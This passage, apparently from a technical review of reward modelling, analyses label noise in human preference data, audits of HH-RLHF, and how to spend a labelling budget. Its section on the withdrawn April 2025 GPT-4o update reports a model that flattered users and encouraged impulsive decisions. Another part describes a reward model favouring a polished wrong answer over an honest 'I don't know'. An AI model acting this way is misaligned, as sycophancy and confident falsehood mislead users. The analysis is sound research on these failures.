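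With 25% label noise and 40,000 comparisons, the new layer improved accuracy over an ordinary reward model by 5.8 and 3.4 points on held-out pairs for two base models with about 2 billion parameters. On *RewardBench* the gains were 6.5 and 13.1 points. When the team added no noise, the gains were 5.4 and 2.7 points on held-out pairs and 8.0 and 4.0 on *RewardBench*. Only the 13.1-point gain was much larger than its equivalent without added noise, so the method mostly improves the reward model in general. With 400,000 noisy comparisons, its advantage on *RewardBench* shrank to about 3 points for both base models, as one would expect if the extra data had already averaged out many of the errors.

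### Wrong answers in automatic checking

Researchers have had a similar dispute about training with automatic checkers. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that a Qwen model gained more than 20 points on a mathematics test even when the rewards were random or the reference answers were wrong, although other model families gained little. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued that the Qwen model had probably already seen the test problems, and found that only correct rewards reliably helped on newly generated problems. As with preference labels, a model can appear to tolerate errors because it hardly needed the labels to learn what the test measures.

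## Audits of real human labels

Experiments that flip labels on purpose measure how much damage a given error rate does, but not how many errors real labels contain. To estimate the real error rate, researchers have two people label the same pairs and count how often they choose the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

### How often people agree

The early RLHF projects all reported agreement rates, and most rates reported since then are no higher. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark for reward models, and *HREF* (2024) is a test of instruction following with four labels per pair.

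| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with one another | 72% |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied the training data | 72.6% |
| | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall question | 61.7% |
| | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
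| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |
| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% |
| | Students, harmlessness | 86% |
| *HREF* | Each labeller with the others | 67% |

These figures depend on the pairs as much as on the people. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with their best labellers on about 85% of the easiest pairs, and with their weakest labellers on about 65% of the hardest. Each of the hardest pairs consisted of two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy, the kind a reward model has to rank late in training. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of those pairs.

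Agreement also depends on what labelers are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, so part of the disagreement was about how to weigh one against the other.

Bai and colleagues' figure is low partly because they chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not their labels. They measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 pairs, which they suspected were harder than usual because their reward model also did several points worse on them.

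### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller misses it independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad (1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 2A - 1.$$

Agreement of 73% then implies an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. If the researchers in the second case were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.

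Stiennon and colleagues report a result that tests this model. On pairs with enough labels, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers all make independent errors at the rate that 72% agreement implies, the majority of three should agree with the researchers 78% of the time, close to the observed figure. If the disagreement came instead from pairs on which everyone chooses at random, with everyone unanimous on the rest, a majority vote would not have raised agreement with the researchers.

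But a lopsided difference in taste would produce the same numbers, because a majority vote treats a minority's real preference exactly like a mistake.

### Slips, tastes and shared biases

In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, a tired labeller who prefers the warm response may click on the blunt one, which is a slip. Another labeller may prefer blunt advice, which is a difference in taste. If most labellers pick a long, confident response without noticing that its advice is bad, they share a bias.

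Agreement among researchers in the summarisation project rose to about 95% after they discussed a pair, which most labellers never do. The increase suggests that many of their disagreements were slips, or at least that they could settle on a common standard.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by reading the disputed pairs. They used two datasets that had kept every labeller's answer, and counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, 39% of pairs diverged; in HelpSteer2, which has three to five, 24% did. They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair.

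| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not labelling errors. The reading of the pairs supports this less firmly than it appears to from the numbers, because none of their ten categories covers careless clicks. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a disagreement caused by a slip would usually be put in one of those categories. Slips alone could also produce the 39%. If four labellers each slipped 12% of the time and never truly disagreed, about 40% of pairs would still have at least one dissenter.

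Better evidence comes from pairs where some labellers strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Slips could explain some of them, but probably not all of them.

Reward models score disputed pairs much like pairs with a clear winner. When Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's majority ratings, the average difference between the two responses' rewards was 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. On pairs that most labellers called a tie, it was only 0.86. Training a policy on these rewards therefore favours one side of a real dispute nearly as strongly as an undisputed winner. Training the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number made it better at recognising disputed pairs.

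### What more labels can fix

Suppose labeller $i$ perceives the difference in reward between two responses as $\Delta + b + e_i$. Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, $b$ is a bias that all labellers share, and $e_i$ is an individual error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent of everyone else's. Averaging over $n$ labellers leaves $b$ untouched and divides the variance of the individual errors by $n$, so the expected squared error is

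$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, going from one labeller to four reduces the error from 1.25 to 0.5, but no number of labellers can bring it below 0.25.

The accuracy of majority votes can fall, not just level off, as labellers are added. The table compares pairs on which each labeller makes a careless mistake 25% of the time with pairs on which a misleading feature, such as length, makes each labeller choose the worse response 60% of the time.

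| Labels per pair | Majority wrong, slips | Majority wrong, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 9 | 5% | 73% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 85% |

A reward model averages labels in a similar way across different but similar pairs. In the sample that Bai and colleagues checked, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the crowdworkers whose labels it was trained on. The sample had only about 320 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if many of the crowdworkers' errors were slips. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out low-confidence labels, or labels from workers with poor agreement, did not improve their reward models, so a label that is right only somewhat more often than chance is still useful.

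For a difference in taste, extra labels only measure the split more precisely.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in comparisons. Both are hard to measure because length and fluency are often real merits. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that correcting for length lowered their policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. Some of that difference may be bias, but a longer summary can also cover more of the post.

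Bai and colleagues give a cleaner example. They had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, an error that one click would have exposed. The reward model trained on their labels also strongly preferred a polished but wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". (Researchers had written both answers by hand, so unfamiliar text may explain part of that failure.)

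### Three audits of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has probably had more audits than any other set of comparisons. Estimates of its share of bad labels range from under 1% to 39%, mainly because the audits count different things.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose between the two responses four times for each pair, and counted three matching choices out of four as a clear verdict. In a training set of 76,256 pairs, GPT-4 clearly preferred the rejected response in 27%. The team set aside another 5% as ties, duplicates, empty responses or toxic content. The share of reversals varied a great deal between parts of the dataset:

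| Part of HH-RLHF | Pairs with a clear verdict | GPT-4 prefers the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 72,652 | 29% |
| Helpfulness test, early models | 2,245 | 24% |
| Helpfulness test, best-of-N responses | 2,591 | 32% |
| Helpfulness test, RLHF-trained models | 1,063 | 45% |
| Harmlessness test | 1,284 | 38% |

For helpfulness, reversals became more common as the models writing the responses improved. When RLHF-trained models wrote the responses, GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed only slightly more often than chance. This fits the low agreement on trained policies' summaries. It is also a problem for collecting comparisons during training, because the most relevant pairs may have the least reliable labels.

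The 27% measures disagreement with GPT-4, though, which also makes mistakes. Asking it four times tests its consistency but not its accuracy. The prompt also always listed the originally chosen response first. If GPT-4 tends to prefer the first response, the true disagreement is higher than 27%, and if it tends to prefer the second, the true disagreement is lower.

Policies that Liu and colleagues trained with DPO on the cleaned data scored higher than those trained on the original data. But the scores came from a reward model from a project that trained on AI feedback, so the difference may only reflect preferences that the reward model shares with GPT-4.

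The 39% comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a trained model's predictions contradict it. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. However, each sample is a single response, while the labels in HH-RLHF record only which of two responses was better, not whether either was good.

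That can make correct labels look wrong. Let a response's rank $u$ be the share of other responses to the prompt that are worse. Against a random rival, it wins with probability $u$. A model that knows the rank but not the rival does best by predicting a win whenever $u$ is above one half, and it is then wrong with probability $\min(u, 1-u)$. On average, that is

$$\int_0^1 \min(u,\,1-u)\,du = \frac14.$$

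So a quarter of the labels would contradict the model's predictions even if labellers made no mistakes. If they make mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$, the share rises to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. A share of 39% would then correspond to an error rate of about 28%, or less if the model misjudges some responses. This conversion is only rough because Cleanlab applies its own thresholds.

The other datasets in the same analysis support this reading. Cleanlab flagged between 1% and 6% of samples in three datasets that rate each response on a scale, but 48% in SHP, whose labels come from comparing the votes on Reddit answers. If 48% of SHP's labels were really flipped, they would carry about 0.2% of the information in clean labels, and 10,000 pairs would be as informative as about 20 clean ones. Yet a reward model trained on 10,000 SHP pairs reached 78% accuracy in the four-dataset test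 by Pukdee and colleagues. The high figures probably reflect the format of the labels at least as much as their quality, although Pan and colleagues describe the figures as severe corruption.

The lowest figures come from *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which audited the 8,552 test pairs. It used an automatic score to select the 450 most unusual pairs, which three AI judges examined. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, or 2.2% of the test set. At least two judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38 (0.4%).

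These counts don't estimate the overall error rate, because nobody checked most of the other 8,102 pairs. The flagged pairs had errors 31.5% of the time, about 1.7 times as often as randomly chosen pairs, which implies a rate of 18% or 19% for random pairs. That is much closer to the GPT-4 audit's figure than 2.2% is. The drop from 191 to 38 also shows that the count depends heavily on how strict the standard is for calling a label wrong.

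All three audits compare human labels with a model's judgments. AI labels do no better when checked this way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback often contradict an independent reward model. If the models favour length or confidence as people do, the audits will miss the label errors this bias causes, which more labels can't fix.

### Measured accuracy when the test labels are wrong

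Test sets usually come from the same labellers as the training data, so their errors also distort the measured accuracy of a reward model. Let $a$ be the reward model's true accuracy and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate of the test labels, and suppose the two make errors independently. The reward model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

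With a true accuracy of $a = 0.8$ and a label error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the reward model scores 65% on the test labels. A perfect one would score $1-\varepsilon$, or 75%. An improvement of 10 points in true accuracy raises the score by only 5, so confirming it takes about four times as many test pairs as it would with error-free labels.

Solving for $a$ gives an estimate of the true accuracy. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% if all their disagreements were slips. The reward model's score of 72.4% on those labels then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%, nearly the same as a single labeller's. Under the same assumption, the highest possible score was about 84%. A reward model can score above the agreement rate, which people often treat as the ceiling, because it doesn't make a labeller's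 random slips.

A good reward model can therefore have low measured accuracy, and errors in the training labels can leave measured accuracy nearly unchanged. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped 10% of HH-RLHF's training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, too little to prompt most developers to investigate.

The formula fails if the reward model's errors match those in the test labels. For example, labellers might prefer the longer response even when it is worse, making 25% of both the training and the test labels wrong. A reward model that learns this bias perfectly is right on 75% of pairs but scores 100% on the test. If the errors were independent, a model with the same true accuracy would score 62.5%, which is lower than its true accuracy.

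### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its official release date of 25 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

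OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was like a biased test set, but with a deployed model. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so if those ratings favoured agreeable answers, the trial did too. A larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the problem. The testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

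The case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from training without the ratings. The case also doesn't show how a standard reward model fails, because users rated single responses in their own conversations, rather than paid labellers comparing responses.

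It is also unclear how many of those users made a mistake. Some may have wanted agreement and been satisfied with it, which would be a matter of taste rather than a mistake. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That treats the ratings as a biased measure of what users want over time. This view is plausible, but a thumbs-up recorded in the moment can't confirm or refute it.

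## Experiments on dividing a fixed labelling budget

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels has to divide that budget among covering more pairs, choosing which responses to pair, and having people judge them more carefully. Few experiments vary more than one of these at a time, and most that do use simulated annotators, so careful labels cost no more than careless ones.

### One label per pair or three

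Suppose random slips flip 25% of the labels. The developer can label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and keep the majority verdict. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has probability

$$3(0.25)^2(0.75) + (0.25)^3 \approx 0.16.$$

If labels are flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, each label on a near-tie keeps a fraction $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of its information, so $n$ labelled pairs are worth as much as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ pairs labelled without error.

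| | 30,000 pairs, one label each | 10,000 pairs, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 25% | 16% |
| Information left in each verdict | 25% | 47% |
| Equivalent error-free labels | 7,500 | 4,700 |

Each majority verdict is more accurate than a single label, but there are too few of them. Much of the extra labelling is also wasted, because the first two labels agree 62.5% of the time and the third then can't change the result. If the developer stops as soon as two labels agree, 30,000 labels cover about 12,600 pairs. These are equivalent to about 6,000 error-free labels, still fewer than the 7,500 from labelling each pair once.

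This calculation assumes that all three labellers would give the same verdict if none of them made a mistake. If they also disagree as the Bradley–Terry model allows, the developer should train on all three votes instead of the majority. This keeps the information in all 7,500 labels, but they cover about a third as many pairs as they would with one label per pair.

Labelling each pair more than once is better when new pairs are expensive. Suppose preparing a pair costs as much as $c$ labels, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt. Labelling each pair once then gives $0.25/(1+c)$ error-free labels per unit of cost, and labelling it three times gives $0.47/(3+c)$. Three labels per pair are therefore better once $c$ exceeds about 1.25. They can also be better at a low flip rate if one response is far better than the other. At a 10% flip rate, the majority verdicts carry more information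 when the rewards differ by about 4 or more, though labels on such pairs carry little information either way.

Majority verdicts also shrink the learned score differences less than single labels do. With 25% flips, a reward model trained on single labels learns a true difference of 2 as 0.80, while one trained on majority verdicts learns it as 1.16. The larger difference roughly doubles the reward variance on such pairs, which could speed up policy training.

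It is worth repeating a small number of labels just to estimate the flip rate. Labelling 1,000 of the pairs twice would estimate a rate of 25% with a standard error of about 1.5 points, provided the disagreements are slips.

### Number, errors and pairing in one experiment

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) varied the number of comparisons, the choice of responses and the rate of label errors in more than 12,000 runs. They took responses from six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained small reward models on embeddings of those responses. Gold reward models supplied between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. They then measured how much each reward model raised the gold reward by picking the best of 500 responses.

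The simulated annotator names the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in gold reward and $\beta$ is the annotator's sensitivity to it. Most errors therefore fall on near-ties. If the differences are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the share of correct labels depends only on the product $\beta s$. It is 67% when the product is 1, 78% when it is 2 and 84% when it is about 3.2. (The paper lists these shares against the spread of single responses' rewards, but they match the spread of the differences, which is $\sqrt2$ times as wide.)

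A labeller who is twice as sensitive to reward differences makes mistakes on a given pair as often as an ordinary labeller does on a pair whose rewards are twice as far apart. A developer can therefore reduce errors by training labellers or by choosing more varied responses, whichever is cheaper. However, the reward model learns little from pairs with very wide reward gaps.

Sun and colleagues don't put the three factors on a common scale, but the choice of pairs had the most drastic effect. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt, the reward models often failed to raise the gold reward. Pairing responses to different prompts instead raised the gold reward substantially. When they paired the best of the ten responses with the worst, pairing across prompts made little difference. The choice of pairs therefore matters most when the responses to each prompt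 are nearly equal in quality, because the labels are then close to random.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this is the usual situation, because the average gap in their randomly chosen pairs was similar to that in the middle-ranked pairs. This similarity is surprising because, if rewards were normally distributed, the two middle responses of ten would differ by about 0.25 standard deviations on average, two random responses by 1.13, and the best and worst by 3.08. Even so, pairing across prompts also beat ordinary random pairs in their main experiment, with 40,000 labels and all six language models. *Reviving The Classics*, a later paper by the same three researchers, also found that cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient.

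It is less clear that people could label these pairs. A gold reward model scores each response separately, so it can compare a poem with tax advice, but a person might not know how to. Such a label also partly reflects which prompt tends to get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt.

The experiment also tested a method that needs no extra labels as an alternative to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pairs. The team trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifier's performance fell less, and it improved more steadily as the number of labels grew. Human error rates are probably above 10% in many datasets, so the classifier is worth testing on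 human labels, and with a trained policy instead of best-of-N.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

The curve of Aouad and colleagues can't isolate the effect of more prompts, but in 2024 Hou and colleagues separated it from the effect of more responses per prompt. Their experiment used about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they kept all the questions and used 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other they used 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the full set.

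A dataset of about 55,000 examples can contain five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. When datasets were the same size, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking correct solutions to new problems. Their lead was larger when they chose from 64 solutions than from 4, so the variety of questions mattered more under stronger optimisation.

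Each label in this test marked a solution as correct or incorrect, so the labels did not depend on taste and probably contained few errors. A new question needs an answer key, while another solution to an old question can be checked against the existing key. The result supports spending on new prompts when they cost about as much as additional solutions, but not necessarily when they cost much more.

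*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found the same pattern in text search, where a model learns which passages answer a query. With a fixed number of labelled passages, covering more queries gave better rankings than labelling more passages per query.

In policy training, by contrast, most of the improvement on Hou and colleagues' tests came early, although they had collected more than 200,000 prompts and the reward kept rising. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped on most tasks, but going beyond four added less. They recommend using many varied prompts for the reward model and a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

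Test sets also need a share of the budget. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy comparisons to find the best way to spend a fixed number of them on testing a reward model. Ranking more responses per prompt made the test a better predictor of best-of-N results, though the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. Ranking more responses made little difference to predictions of PPO results.

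A developer can also change how the responses to one prompt are related. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the model write responses that branch like a tree, so that many share an opening and differ only after some point. Labels on such pairs show which continuation of the same opening is better. Policies trained this way won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines on three tasks. In theory, the uncertainty about rewards shrinks in the most favourable case by a factor of $\log n/\log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, ignoring constants, which is about 4.4 for 30,000 comparisons.

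### Early or late labels

When labelling continues during training, the budget must also be divided between rounds. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to spend more of the budget in the early rounds and to choose pairs whose predicted rewards were close. A likely reason why early spending helps is that early labels improve the policy that writes all the later responses.

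The experiments used a simulated annotator and assumed that every label cost the same. People may take longer over close pairs and make more mistakes on them, so the advantage of such pairs could shrink or disappear with human labellers.

### Graded labels

A developer can ask labellers for finer grades, such as "slightly better" or "about the same", instead of buying more labels. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1, the share of people who would prefer the first response. The reward model then learns to predict that number instead of a win or a loss. Their theory assumes that labellers' grades average out to the true share.

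If 80% of people would prefer the first response, a win-or-lose label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If labellers can also answer "same", recorded as 0.5, they can reach the same average by answering 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which lowers the variance to 0.06. On a five-step scale that includes 0.8, the variance could be zero, because every labeller could choose 0.8.

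The team tested this by using a 27-billion-parameter reward model to generate labels of each type for the same pairs. They trained two small reward models five times on each set of labels and tested them on *RewardBench*.

| Type of label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three steps | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five steps | 81.0% | 85.8% |
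| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a "same" option. The finer labels raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset by at most about half a point, so the extra detail mainly helped the reward models generalise.

Grades from real labellers would probably help less. The simulated grades matched, on average, the true share of people who would prefer a response, whereas a person can only guess that share. The small gain that Qin and colleagues got from GPT-4's grades also suggests that the benefit would be smaller in practice. The team suggests telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, but didn't test this instruction on people.

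Ties were about as useful as decisive labels when the training data included both. With 32,768 pairs in total, replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the decisive pairs with ties had no consistent effect on *RewardBench* accuracy. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit them by giving every response the same score. Some developers already pay for such labels and discard them. According to the same work, the Llama 3 team asked labellers for four levels of preference, then merged the top two and dropped the pairs in the bottom two.

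### Fewer, more careful labels

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project offers rare evidence about how people should label. In one test, Liu and colleagues had the same people check three similar sets of pairs, giving them a different amount of help with each set. They then trained a reward model for each set by adding it to the same starting data.

| Help given to labellers | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
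| No newly checked pairs | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before checking, the three sets produced reward models within 0.6 points of one another, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the last is too large to explain that way. The protocol required labellers to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, which would expose errors that a quick reading misses.

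The test doesn't include labelling times, so it can't show whether careful labels are the best use of a fixed budget. When errors are random slips on near-ties, a label that takes three times as long is worthwhile only if it provides at least as much information as three quick ones. If the quick labels are wrong 25% of the time, the careful one must be wrong less than 7% of the time. The extra time is most likely to be worthwhile for faults that nearly every hurried labeller misses.

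AI checking was a poor substitute for human checking unless it drew on human labels. Filtering the pairs with language models raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The team also focused on pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

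This combined process kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the final average score on reward-model benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong rather than just uncertain. These scores do not measure the performance of trained policies.

### Judges that need few labels

A model needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge responses if it can already recognise a good answer. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric, a short list of criteria for judging two particular responses. One rubric required a complete summary that didn't break off mid-sentence. A second model of the same size, with no training on preferences for this task, then used the rubric to choose the better response.

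Without a rubric, the second model averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks. It averaged 85.6% with rubrics from a generator trained on 1,000 examples, and only 86.0% when the generator was trained on 12,000. Training the judge as well brought a further gain, which levelled off after about 3,000 examples. By contrast, the reward models of Gao and colleagues hardly beat chance with fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

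The number of examples understates what went into the training, because a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics that the generator learned from. This larger model compared the chosen and rejected responses in detail, and the team kept only rubrics that led to the recorded preference. The early plateau may therefore reflect the larger model's limits as much as how little there was to learn.

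Pretrained knowledge can evidently replace many labels when the criteria are widely shared, such as completeness or factual accuracy. A developer can't learn from it how a particular group of users weighs warmth against brevity, and the larger model's biases may enter every rubric. The team tested accuracy on fixed pairs and trained no policies, so it is also unknown how accurate these judges would stay if a policy were optimised against them.

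### Matching the remedy to the shortage

Two methods from earlier experiments also saved labels. On real text, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched 8,192 ordinary ones, and the online procedure of Asghari and colleagues needed about a tenth as many labels as offline collection.

| What is short | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, when responses are cheap | Pair the best of many responses with another one | Two studies with simulated annotators; the fourfold saving rests on one study |
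| Variety of prompts | Label more prompts, with fewer responses to each | One study in RLHF, on mathematics |
| Differences between responses to one prompt | Pair responses to different prompts | Two studies by one team, with simulated annotators |
| Labels on the current policy's responses | Collect labels during training | Several studies; the tenfold saving rests on one study |
| Correct labels, when errors are random slips | Label more pairs once each, unless new pairs are expensive | Theory only |
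| Correct labels, when people overlook faults | Give labellers more time and better tools | One study |
| Reliable labels in a large existing dataset | Check the labels and reverse the doubtful ones | Several studies |
| Detail in each label | Ask for grades and keep the ties | Several studies; the large gain rests on one study |
| Labels of any kind | Use a pretrained judge with rubrics | One study |
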